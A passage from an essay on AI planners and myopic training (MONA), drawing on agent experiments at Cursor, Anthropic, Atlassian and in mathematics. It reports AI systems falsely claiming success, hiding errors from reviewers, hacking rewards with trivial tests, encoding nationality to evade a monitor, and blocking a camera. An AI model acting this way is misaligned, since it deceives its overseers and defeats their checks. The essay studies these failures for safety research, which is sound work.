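Lin tried several arrangements for the browser before settling on one. He began with a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a plan and then lost track of it, often reporting success when most of the work remained. Later he gave a group of agents equal status and a shared file in which each noted what it was doing. They kept the file locked for so long that twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but with nobody in charge, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. None of them took on the project as a whole, and the work continued for long periods without progress.

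A separate planner solved much of this. It set out the approach, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. But the plan could not change during a round, so agents that had gone in a bad direction kept going until the next one. Lin then removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went. The executor could change course at any moment, and its instructions encouraged it to, but it became erratic. It paused at random, stopped starting new agents, did the coding itself and declared the work finished too early. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once, from exploring the code to merging the workers' changes.

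The final design restored the planner and limited it mostly to planning. A root planner keeps all the user's instructions and writes tasks but no code. It can hand a large part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker receives one task and no information about the rest of the system. When it finishes, it sends the planner that set the task a report of its findings, concerns and any departures from the instructions. A report like this could have brought the unrequested corrosion finding to the planner in week 6.

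Cursor evidently needed a planning layer, but its experience does not show that such projects always do, because Lin changed models and prompts during the same period and each failed design had other faults, such as the locks. It also does not show that the planner must be one continuous agent. Lin wrote in January that the system still needed periodic fresh starts, because agents drifted or got tunnel vision when they ran for too long. A long memory could therefore make a planner worse, at least with those models.

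The workers' narrowness also poses a safety risk, because a planner could use them to get something that people had refused it. Lin reports no case of this.

### Several planners have to agree

Dividing the planning meant that two planners sometimes built the same thing in different ways without knowing it, or undid each other's changes to the same files. When Lin set the older system to work on SQLite with the model Grok 4.5, the agents made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts. They had produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries, when Cursor paused the run.

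In the redesigned system, planners must make design decisions themselves and divide the work so that no two branches decide the same question. Agents record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a link to it, which the compiler checks. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the links pass the result to every agent it affects. A worker may also break central code on purpose and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that encounters the error can read the comment and adapt.

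Both systems tried to build SQLite with the same models and amount of time. After four hours, the new one had passed 73–85% of the hidden tests, compared with 11–77% for the old one. With one pairing of models, both eventually passed every test, but the old system used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. The models were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the arrangement, but Lin changed too many things at once to show how much the shared documents contributed. The arrangement did not work with GPT-5.6 Sol, which went into runaway spirals, so Cursor fell back on the older GPT-5.5.

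This way of spreading a discovery works only if the discovery breaks something. The corrosion finding wouldn't break anything, so a chemistry project would need another way to find out which tasks a discovery affects. The SQLite agents also had an 835-page manual that specified what to build. They had to revise their designs often, but nothing they found could have made the project pointless.

Cursor generally gives the planning to its strongest models. In the cheapest run, the planner produced a small fraction of the tokens but about two-thirds of the $1,339 bill. Lin's explanation is that only a few moments in a large task need the best model, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. This partly fits Soares's expectation that a divided system would still have one piece with most of the intelligence. But the workers were hardly simple. The Decoder reports that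 the worker model, Composer 2.5, scores about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5. (Whether a much weaker model could do the planning is a separate question.)

People kept the job of revising the project goal. Cursor's first instructions for the browser asked agents to implement the official specifications, and the agents spent a lot of effort on obscure features that hardly anybody uses. The first simple version also had a structure that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions for both problems, and says that agents will follow bad instructions to the end. After he rewrote them, agents in a later run broke the code apart and reorganised it, and most of it worked again within a few days. This seems to fit Christiano's picture, in which people can change what a system pursues by changing its prompt. It is weak evidence, though, because the engineers changed the instructions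 between runs, and a planner that starts afresh with new instructions has no old goal to defend.

### Changing direction in mathematics

Mathematical research is closer to the electrolyte search, since finding the right sequence of steps often amounts to solving the problem. In the workbench that Zheng and colleagues built, a project coordinator therefore starts by discussing the problem with the user. It writes down a research question and some goals, which the user can correct and must approve, then opens a workstream for each goal. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can assign work to agents that write code, search the literature or attempt proofs. An agent cannot mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts it. Failed attempts stay in the shared files so agents in later workstreams can learn from them.

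Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, gave the system an open question about whether every finite group has a certain kind of minimal description. One workstream tried to prove that it does and another tried to disprove it. A coordinator found some descriptions that lacked the property, recognised that they did not settle the question, and decided to stop with a sharper conjecture. A reviewing agent then noticed a method that might prove the original claim. The coordinator changed direction and wrote up a proof, but a reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected draft, thought its strategy very clever, and saw how to fill the gap. The most important change of subgoal therefore came from a reviewer rather than a planner, and the project might have ended with the rejected draft if Lackenby had not known the field.

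In another case, a coordinator found by calculation that a conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2. It switched to a version for larger n and got a new proof strategy from another model. The switch slightly revised the goal itself, in a way most mathematicians would probably accept.

Even so, Zheng and colleagues consider the models' judgement far behind people's when a plan runs into unexpected trouble. Occasionally an agent that cannot repair an argument rewrites it until the reviewers no longer detect the error, or the agent and its reviewers keep disagreeing while the reasoning gets worse with each round. In either case, a workstream coordinator can pass the problem up to the project coordinator, which can ask the user for help. In the electrolyte search, the equivalent would be for the planner to report the corrosion and ask the company's chemists what to try next.

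The workbench can also run without a user. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested it that way on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its collection of hard mathematical problems. The workbench solved 23 of 48 problems, a record at the time. As with Anthropic's system, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of using more tokens, because the underlying model normally takes the test under a token limit and the workbench had none. Each problem also came with a fixed goal and one correct answer, so nobody had to decide what was worth working on.

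In *MathCoPilot* (2026), the mathematician does more of the planning. The plan record is a proof outline that both the mathematician and the agents can edit. The mathematician can ask an agent to prove each step outright or break it into smaller steps.

### A repository in place of a planner

In the compiler project, a loop started one Claude session after another in each of 16 containers. Every session got the same prompt, which described the whole compiler and told Claude to break the problem into pieces, choose what to do next and keep going. A session claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two sessions claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. The sessions updated progress files for later sessions and, when stuck, often listed the approaches that had failed. According to Carlini, Claude usually picked the next most obvious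 problem.

This setup is similar to the flat team that failed at Cursor, and it probably succeeded largely because of the tests. A compiler either translates a program correctly or it doesn't, and people had already written large suites of test programs. Each failing test was a subgoal that nobody had to think up, and the pass rate measured progress. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The model mattered as well. He used Opus 4.6, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had been unable to produce a compiler that could handle any large real project.

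The tests were no longer enough when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it is one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this himself by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with Claude's compiler, so each agent could work on a different group of files. When new features kept breaking old ones near the end, he added automatic checks to stop such changes. He also gave some agents permanent roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

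The repository and its tests therefore held the record of the plan, measured progress and supplied most of the subgoals, but they could not provide a new way to divide the work when the old one stopped helping. Carlini had spread the planning over nearly 2,000 short sessions. Each had the whole goal in its prompt and chose its own task, so the sessions were not workers in the narrow sense.

An electrolyte project could copy the progress files and the claims on tasks, but not the tests. Testing a cell meant to last 1,000 charges takes months, and a failure doesn't show which chemical to try next. The method that used GCC also depended on having a compiler that already gave the right answers, and research rarely has an equivalent source of right answers.

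Claude's compiler and Cursor's browser agents both show harmless versions of the problem Carlsmith describes, in which a system that meets a limit finds a route just outside the rule. Some computers need 16-bit code to start Linux. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, but Claude's compiler produced over 60. The finished compiler therefore calls GCC for this stage, though Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies. Cursor's agents brought in outside libraries after their instructions had told them to build the browser from scratch. Lin attributed this to an oversight in the instructions, and a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected it.

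### The case for one continuous loop

Passing work between models loses information, and as models improve, dividing the work is sometimes no longer worth this loss. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, used to have a lead model send requests to a specialist subagent for each product. The lead model got back summaries without the raw results or error messages, so it repeated searches and had trouble recovering when something failed. The company replaced this system with a single model that works in one context for up to 150 steps. The new system's accuracy on Atlassian's own set of difficult questions was 77%, up from 71% for the old one. Atlassian's engineers now describe the specialists as a workaround for earlier models, which struggled with long contexts and many tools.

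Atlassian calls the new design "Long Horizon", but a task must finish within 20 minutes. The old system was limited to a few steps and ten minutes, so some of the improvement may come from the extra steps and time. When a question has several independent parts, the new system still divides the work, starting a copy of itself with a clean context for each part.

Delegation can also burden the model that delegates. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes four subagents working on a program when the lead model suggested checking on them. The check copied one subagent's whole transcript, tens of thousands of tokens, into the lead model's context, and a second check did the same. Beyond the one-time cost of the tokens, the transcripts stayed in the context and competed for attention in every later decision. Two subagents had also separately worked out how the same part of the program functioned.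 Garg recommends keeping tasks that need the same understanding together.

Garg still favours subagents, because they can keep noise away from the lead model if it doesn't read their transcripts. His evidence is one session, and the claim that the checks cost more than anything else came from the model. In *The rise and fall of Fable* (2026), a developer describes an 80-minute run in which delegation worked as Garg hopes. The lead model finished with only about 18% of its context in use.

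These experiences are compatible. If a job fits in one context, dividing it may lose more than it gains. A week of work on a browser doesn't fit in one context, so something has to decide what the planner sees. In the electrolyte search, short reports would keep the planner's context uncluttered, but they might leave out the cell that turned brown.

The proposal to keep tasks short may also become harder to follow. If better models can do more work without dividing it, a company that divides it for safety may get worse results than a competitor that doesn't.

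### Can a whole pursue a goal that no part holds?

In each of these projects, somebody had put the goal into at least one model's prompt, so at least one part held the goal that the whole system pursued. The compiler project does show that a system can pursue a goal for much longer than any part holds it. It ran for two weeks, though every session ended and the next began with only the prompt and the repository. The whole system had agency in the sense that it steered toward a goal, but this tells us little about whether any session had goals of its own, which nobody tested.

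A group of agents might also come to pursue a goal that nobody wrote down. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that individually lack it. It calls for safeguards both on each agent and on the interactions between agents, such as audits and reputation systems for the latter. Drexler also thought that agent-like behaviour emerging from many services would need study.

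Notes are one way this could happen. Ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings, which then affect what the next insect does. Lin deliberately built something similar into Cursor's newer system. The agents own a folder called the Field Guide, and every new agent starts with its main page. They decide what goes into the folder, subject only to a length limit. They are meant to record surprises so that the next agent doesn't have to rediscover them, and Lin calls the early results promising.

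The electrolyte project could have a guide like this. Suppose that in week 9 a planning call writes: "The company questioned the budget after a long report. Keep reports short." The note is true, and it helps the next call do its job. Every later call follows it, and a few add similar advice. By week 30 the company knows very little about the project, although no call set out to conceal anything. Replacing the model or starting a new call would not help, because the advice is in the guide. Somebody could delete the note, but they would first have to read the guide and recognise that the advice was keeping the company uninformed.

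Lin suggests training models to write notes for their successors, with higher rewards for notes that capture more of what matters. If those rewards depended on how well later agents did, a worker would be trained on what happened after its task ended, so its horizon would no longer be short.

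## Must a far-sighted planner be trained on distant results?

Developers could also train a planner on what happens long after its decisions. They would run many projects, measure how each one ended, and reinforce the decisions that came before good results. Developers can use this outcome-based training even if nobody can recognise a good plan, as long as they have a way to recognise a good result.

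A planner can also get its foresight from an overseer's forecast. For example, a chemist reads the planner's task list for week 7 and estimates how much it will help the project. The developers immediately reward the planner based on that estimate, and they don't adjust the reward for what happens in week 38.

The planner can also imitate a far-sighted process. Developers can collect the decisions of good research managers and train the planner to make the same ones. Because these managers look months ahead when they decide, a good copy will seem far-sighted even though no reward depended on a later event.

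The choice matters because outcome-based training reinforces whatever raised the measured result, including things that nobody noticed.

### One choice under three objectives

The most developed version of training on forecasts is *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in January 2025 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. This can take a single step, such as flattering a user, but MONA is designed to prevent the kind that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a reward that the system collects later.

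Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action a in each state s that maximises

r(s₀, a₀) + E[γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for a step, E means the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Pure myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves only

r(s₀, a₀).

MONA also ignores all later rewards, but it adds a second term for the present step:

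rᴵ(s₀, a₀) + rᴬ(s₀, a₀).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is non-myopic approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the project's prospects. She makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the planner in the electrolyte search can do one of three things. It can tidy the week's reports (A), which earns a small reward immediately. It can start test cells from a second solvent family (B). Or it can request a routine-looking change to the test rig (C), which will later make worn cells appear healthy. The overseer doesn't detect the trick in C, but she sees no use in the change either.

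| Action | Reward now | Later measured return | Approval | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | Myopic total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tidy reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| B: test new solvents | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | **3** |
| C: change the rig | 0 | 10 | 0 | **10** | 0 | 0 |

The planner picks C under ordinary training, A under pure myopia, and B under MONA. Discounting could not have led it to pick B. If later returns count for a fraction g of their value, the totals for A, B and C are 1, 4g and 10g, so the planner picks C when g is above 0.1 and A when it is below. B never wins because its measured later return is smaller than C's and both are discounted equally. The approval adds information that the measurements lack about which later results the company would want.

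Even if the overseer's forecast is fairly poor, MONA still trains the planner to pick B as long as she scores it above 1 and above C. If she badly underrates B, the planner tidies reports and wastes a week.

### What the planner gains by controlling the future

Farquhar and colleagues state their main safety claim as a theorem about control incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A system has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from the system's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the system's objective.

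Under ordinary training, the week-7 list affects the state of the laboratory in every later week, and through it every later reward. The planner therefore has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. Under MONA, training adjusts the week-7 choice using only that week's reward and approval. Nothing in week 8 or later can affect either, so the planner has an incentive to control only the week-7 state, reward and approval.

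The planner still has an incentive to mislead the person who gives the approval. A model whose character comes from earlier training might also set up reward hacks that MONA never encouraged.

A myopic system can stumble on a long-term strategy even if it is perfectly optimised. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects the highest possible return, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Short-sighted optimisation could lead to a harmful scheme by the same kind of luck, though they think this is highly unlikely for real schemes, which are usually hard to find without looking for them.

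### Three experiments, and one that failed

The MONA paper compared ordinary training with MONA in three small settings built to encourage reward hacking. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training credited earlier actions with later rewards.

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. Gemini earned a reward for the share of the tests its code passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted lists. It earned less of the measured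 reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers held back.

It isn't obvious why MONA worked here, as Filan (2025) pointed out in an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA. If only correctness were rewarded, MONA would give the model no reason to write thorough tests, because trivial tests are also correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being told to. He thinks this is realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA can work if the scoring only slightly favours the honest route, but if it favours neither route, the result depends on what the model happens to try first.

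The loan experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Income and expenses pointed to that decision only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for the rewarded decision and lost 1 point for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points.

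The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to describe the same finances more critically when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when it made the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's performance did not change.

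This experiment is better evidence about the myopic half of MONA than about approval. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it encouraged mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone, so the penalty evidently had little effect.

Approval mattered more in the third setting, a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to push in only one. It could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The researchers computed the approval from how a well-behaved agent would value each position, then added random noise to imitate a poor forecaster.

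Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, but agents that optimised one step ahead did not. Noisier approval made the short-sighted agents less reliable at the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. The electrolyte example has no such middle setting because B and C pay off at the same distance, whereas on the grid, blocking the camera took longer than the honest route. An agent that always blocked the camera at first stopped doing so under MONA.

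A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

The results support the theorem in cases where the researchers knew the hack in advance. Both experiments with language models lasted only two steps, far fewer than a research project would take.

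The coding and loan results also show why scoring each step of a system's work, the common form of process supervision, is not enough. The ordinarily trained models were scored this way and still learned to hack, because rewards from the second step also affected what they learned to do in the first.

### Reading a result and being rewarded for it

A planner trained with MONA can revise its plan as often as the findings require, because MONA keeps results out of the reward but leaves them in the state. In week 7, the planner reads about the corrosion in the plan record and writes a new list, which the overseer scores before any worker starts on it. In week 8, the planner reads what those workers found. Their findings can affect its next list, but they are not used to reward the list that produced them.

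Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, describes how this could work, following a proposal from Holden Karnofsky. The system thinks in a sealed environment, without access to people or the live internet, and then proposes a step. Usually the step goes ahead, but occasionally people stop the system and judge the proposal without carrying it out. The resulting training reinforces or discourages only what the system did since its previous proposal, and treats everything earlier as fixed. An approved planner can therefore act in the world for 40 weeks, but no training update covers a period in which its actions had consequences.

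The size of a step matters a great deal, because MONA offers no protection within one. A weekly list of 50 tasks has room for all the pieces of a hidden contract with an outside laboratory. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make the step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and much too small for the system to do unacceptable harm in one step. The company might therefore want lists of ten tasks, which would mean five times as many approvals. (Whether people would have time to give them is a separate question.)

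### Forecasts that depend on results

A company would want the overseer's forecasts to be as accurate as possible, and the obvious way to do that is to try the plan out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications by replacing the model that rated the summaries with a trial run. A frozen model, which training did not change, read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval score. The reward hacking came back, even though the model being trained was still trained to optimize only one step ahead. It again learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the tone swayed the frozen model.

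In the electrolyte example, a trial run on the altered rig would raise C's approval from 0 to 10. Approval can depend on results to different degrees, and Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | In the electrolyte search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the project herself | She approves a list if she could build on it | Ideas she couldn't carry through earn nothing |
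| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the planner | She approves a promising solvent that she couldn't develop herself | She still has to see why it is promising |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders bet on how many charges the final cell will survive | Traders may foresee a false reading and bet on it |
| A simulation or trial run | A model carries out the plan and a program scores it | Tricks that work in the trial earn approval |
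| The real result | The company waits until week 40 | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

An overseer who learns from experience could move down this table without anyone intending it. Suppose she sees actions like B and C in every project, and after each project moves her approval a tenth of the way towards the measured return. After three projects, B still leads by 3.27 to 2.71. After four, C leads by 3.44 to 3.34, and MONA starts to reinforce the change to the test rig. The theorem holds at every step. The planner never receives a reward for a later result, but the overseer has learned which actions precede high readings and rewards them immediately.

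The overseer can't ignore results, or she would still be approving the corroding solvents. She could raise her approval only when she can explain why an action worked. Chemistry might explain a new solvent's success, for example, while nobody could say why a routine change to the rig had helped. The company could also retest the cells on equipment that the planner cannot affect, so that C's measured return falls and the overseer learns the right lesson. But the first measure discards useful patterns that nobody understands yet, and the second works only against tricks that the other equipment would expose.

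### Are forecasts really safer than results?

Richard Ngo argued against myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. Part of his case was mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Then a developer can define an ordinary reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An ordinary agent adds the value it expects from the next state, which cancels the subtracted term, so it ends up ranking actions exactly as M does. Every system of approval thus has a matching system of long-term rewards that favours the same behaviour. If planning far ahead helps an agent earn those rewards, it also helps a myopically trained agent earn approval. Myopic training therefore doesn't guarantee myopic cognition, meaning thinking that takes no account of distant consequences.

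Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, agreed with this in his reply but defended myopic training on other grounds. Since nobody is going to write down the matching reward, he compared the mistakes people are likely to make with each method. He argued that a small mistake in a simple reward can encourage catastrophe, because almost any simple reward favours convergent instrumental subgoals, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to, because the overseer looks at each action. For example, one agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each action would not have approved.

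Ngo answered that an overseer who wants results will approve of whatever she expects to produce them, including gaining resources. If she approves of actions because they lead to more berries, the agent will learn to acquire whatever helps it gather berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove if she saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo thought an equally attentive overseer could also penalise this under ordinary training. They came to think they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah expected that people often could, particularly if the overseer had AI help and was more capable than the agent.

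The second laboratory suggests that each of them is partly right. An overseer who calculates that extra resources would gain the project 320 tasks will approve of asking for them, so MONA teaches the planner to seek resources. But it gives the planner less reason to seek them secretly. Tasks that quietly set up a forbidden contract would displace more useful-looking tasks from the list, so a list containing them should score a little lower under MONA. Ordinary training would reinforce those tasks because they raise the project's output.

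Ngo's other example was a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. The overseer judges the first paragraph by predicting the rest of the book, and the propaganda she imagines persuades her. Ngo argued that if her predictions aren't detailed enough for this to happen, they won't be detailed enough to judge good long-term work either. For example, someone who approves the parts for a rocket has to foresee months in advance which bolts the rocket will need.

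Lindner, discussing this case with Filan, accepted that a manipulative novelist could score well under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to produce one, because the early steps of a manipulative plan would usually look strange or pointless to the overseer. Filan replied that the danger is an overseer who foresees that the plan will score well but not how it will do so, and therefore approves it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't reward the plan, and one who sees exactly how it works will reject it.

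He suggested that this could happen when a system creates another optimiser, such as a company or a computer program. The electrolyte planner might propose an automatic search for the settings and mixtures that give the best reading after 1,000 charges. The overseer can predict that the search will find something with an excellent reading, but not whether the reading will come from a better solvent or a fault in the rig. Lindner agreed that basing approval on such a forecast makes it depend on the outcome again, and said he had no general way to design approval that avoids this. This is a serious gap for a re-planner, because setting up searches is a large part of its job.

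### What happens inside a step

Even with perfect approvals, training shapes the thinking that comes before each proposal. Byrnes grants that process-based supervision prevents the problem it targets, in which a system gets away with a little power-seeking, earns a better result and does more of it next time. He is more worried about what a system learns while it thinks. Under Karnofsky's version of this supervision, a system could brainstorm for five hours in ways nobody can follow before proposing to send one email.

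During those hours, training rewards any skill that helps the system improve the proposal. These skills include planning several moves ahead, inventing new strategies, recognizing gaps in its own knowledge, and predicting how the auditors will react. Byrnes argues that a system with these skills has most of what it needs to make a proposal the first step of a dangerous plan.

He also thinks it would probably come to care about the future. Auditors judge proposals partly by their expected consequences, so a system that forms its own expectations about those consequences will predict the audits better, and may come to prefer some consequences to others. If it ever gave up immediate approval for a later gain, training would correct it. But as long as its long-term preferences lead it to proposals that auditors like, training strengthens those preferences. They might conflict with winning approval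 only in a situation unlike any in training, when a correction could arrive too late.

This argument would apply at least as strongly to a planner trained on outcomes, so it doesn't favour outcome-based training. Byrnes thinks developers will need to shape a system's motives more directly under either method. He also says his view assumes future AI that learns mainly through reinforcement, as he thinks people do, and may not apply to language models. A short enough thinking period would reduce the worry, but he doubts that such a system could do much useful work. In the electrolyte project, the company could let the planner think for ten minutes rather than five hours, but would have to find out whether ten minutes is enough to rethink a plan after the corrosion report.

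### What approval costs

A planner that earns approval only for steps whose value the overseer can see will miss some good ones. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would make such a move difficult or even impossible to learn. Rewarding AlphaGo's strange move was safe because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure of success may be wrong, a strange strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks people can still mostly find and fix.

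Byrnes expects the loss in performance to become enormous with more capable systems, perhaps so large that they could do nothing significant. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose emailing its bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This could be the right question, but the auditor would need to understand a lot of the design to know that. Because the system optimises only for the audit scores, they have to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look much like it, not just confirm that it is reasonable. Byrnes concludes that the auditor would have to redo a large part of the project herself.

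Proposals to gather information are especially hard to judge. Suppose a system proposes buying a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can tell whether she would be unsure, but not whether the system is. The system will therefore learn to request information that seems useful to her, which may not be what it needs.

Re-planning consists largely of proposals whose value is hard to see without knowing the earlier work. In week 6, the best next step might be to reopen a cell that turned brown in week 2, and only somebody who had read hundreds of reports would see why. It would help if the planner cited the old report and explained why it matters. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it also gives the planner more opportunity to talk the overseer into a bad step.

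Lindner is more optimistic, because judging an idea is easier than having it. He told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would never have thought of it, so his feedback might train a system to do research better than he does. Feedback from better researchers might take it further. A theorem in *MONA* partly supports this. If the approval equals the future return that an expert would get by taking over after the step, the best MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. Unlike a perfect imitator, it can improve on each of the expert's choices. The theorem assumes that the approval is exactly right, and Byrnes doubts that an auditor without the context could achieve that.

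Go might provide a test. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner liked the proposal, but it was still only an idea at the time of their interview in June 2025. Filan also doubted that Move 37 was such a bad case for MONA. Lee Sedol thought about the move for a long time when he returned to the board, and commentators seemed to follow the idea once they had seen it. Some openings that AI programs discovered were harder to appreciate, but Filan thought looking ten moves ahead was often enough in a game of around 200.

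Go is a favorable example for the method because its rules determine what each move does, so an overseer can play through ten moves in her head. A chemist overseeing ten weeks of experiments on a new solvent can't predict the results this way, so she will often have to approve a step because it is sensible to try, without foreseeing where it leads. That may be enough for much of research, but it won't let her pick the best experiment from a dozen sensible ones.

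### Copying a far-sighted process

Training a planner by imitation doesn't require anyone to score its steps. The developers compare its decision with what a good research manager did in the same situation, and training reduces the difference. *Open Problems in Myopia* explains that a system trained purely to imitate in the present would never imitate badly now to make a later imitation easier. If the person it copies would only do safe things, a perfect copy would too, but every real copy is imperfect and might do something unsafe.

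Ngo claimed that a competitive myopic system needs an overseer who can predict the consequences of its actions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, answered that the system could imitate an idealised person who answers questions with help from many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. That group might plan years ahead. A system that imitated it would do well on long tasks, but its own objective would only be to match the group's next answer.

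Others thought this made the word "myopic" nearly meaningless, because a system that perfectly imitates an agent that plans for distant rewards will do whatever the agent does. Hubinger answered that the imitator and the agent can differ internally. An imitator would reproduce the agent's odd habits, while a system that shared the agent's goal would drop any habit that interfered with that goal. Ngo asked what in the training would favour a system that thinks about how the group would pursue a goal over one that simply pursues it. Both would give the same answers in training, and the dispute did not settle which one training would produce.

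The dispute continued in the comments on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021, posted as evhub). One commenter asked whether myopia might be limited to toy objectives, so that any objective powerful enough to be useful in the real world would not be myopic.

The supply of examples limits how well a re-planner can learn by imitation in practice. Many records show how managers run a project from week to week, but few show a manager recognising that most of the remaining tasks have become pointless. Imitation also may not produce a better planner than the people it copies. It could still give a planner ordinary competence without rewarding it for distant results, and training on approval could then improve on that. Language models already get some of their foresight from imitation, since they learn to predict text by people who were planning ahead.

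### Lead models trained on outcomes

Developers who want the best performance can more simply keep the workers narrow and train the planner on the final result. The idea goes back to feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in the early 1990s. A manager sets tasks for the managers below it and rewards them for doing as it asked, even if the task doesn't help with the larger goal. The lower levels don't need to know that goal. The manager at the top learns from the reward for the whole task.

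Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a similar division for Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026. It used reinforcement learning to train a lead model to split up tasks and hand the parts to subagents, whose weights stayed frozen. Early in training, an extra reward encouraged the lead model to run subagents in parallel. Moonshot then phased out this reward so that success on the whole task would count most.

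Freezing the workers is useful in practice because, apart from luck, a better result then reflects how the planner used them. It also means that only the planner is trained on outcomes. The workers can be as short-sighted as the safety proposal requires, while training rewards the planner for foresight over the whole task, including any trick that raises the final score. In the electrolyte example, this method reinforces C if the planner ever tries it.

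But such systems train on tasks much shorter than 40 weeks, and extending those tasks would be hard. Using 10,000 complete electrolyte projects as training examples would take 400,000 weeks of project time, or about 7,700 years. Running them side by side would require thousands of laboratories, and the first reward would still arrive after 40 weeks. Ngo accepted that training a system to plan over years or decades would have to rely partly on predictions, because waiting for the results would take too long.

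A developer can train the planner on the results of shorter tasks instead of distant ones, and hope that the skill carries over to longer tasks. This is cheaper than paying experts to forecast the value of every step, and a program can often check the result of a short task. The planner would then start a 40-week project having never been rewarded for a result that distant, but with habits learned from thousands of shorter tasks in which only the final score counted.

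## Does revising subgoals lead a planner to revise its own goals?

A planner that practised on thousands of shorter tasks would have learned to drop a subgoal that no longer serves the higher goal. Without this habit, it would be useless in week 6 of the electrolyte search. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, describe how the same habit might turn a well-behaved AI system against its instructions. If they are right, re-planning is a source of danger no matter how developers trained the planner to do it.

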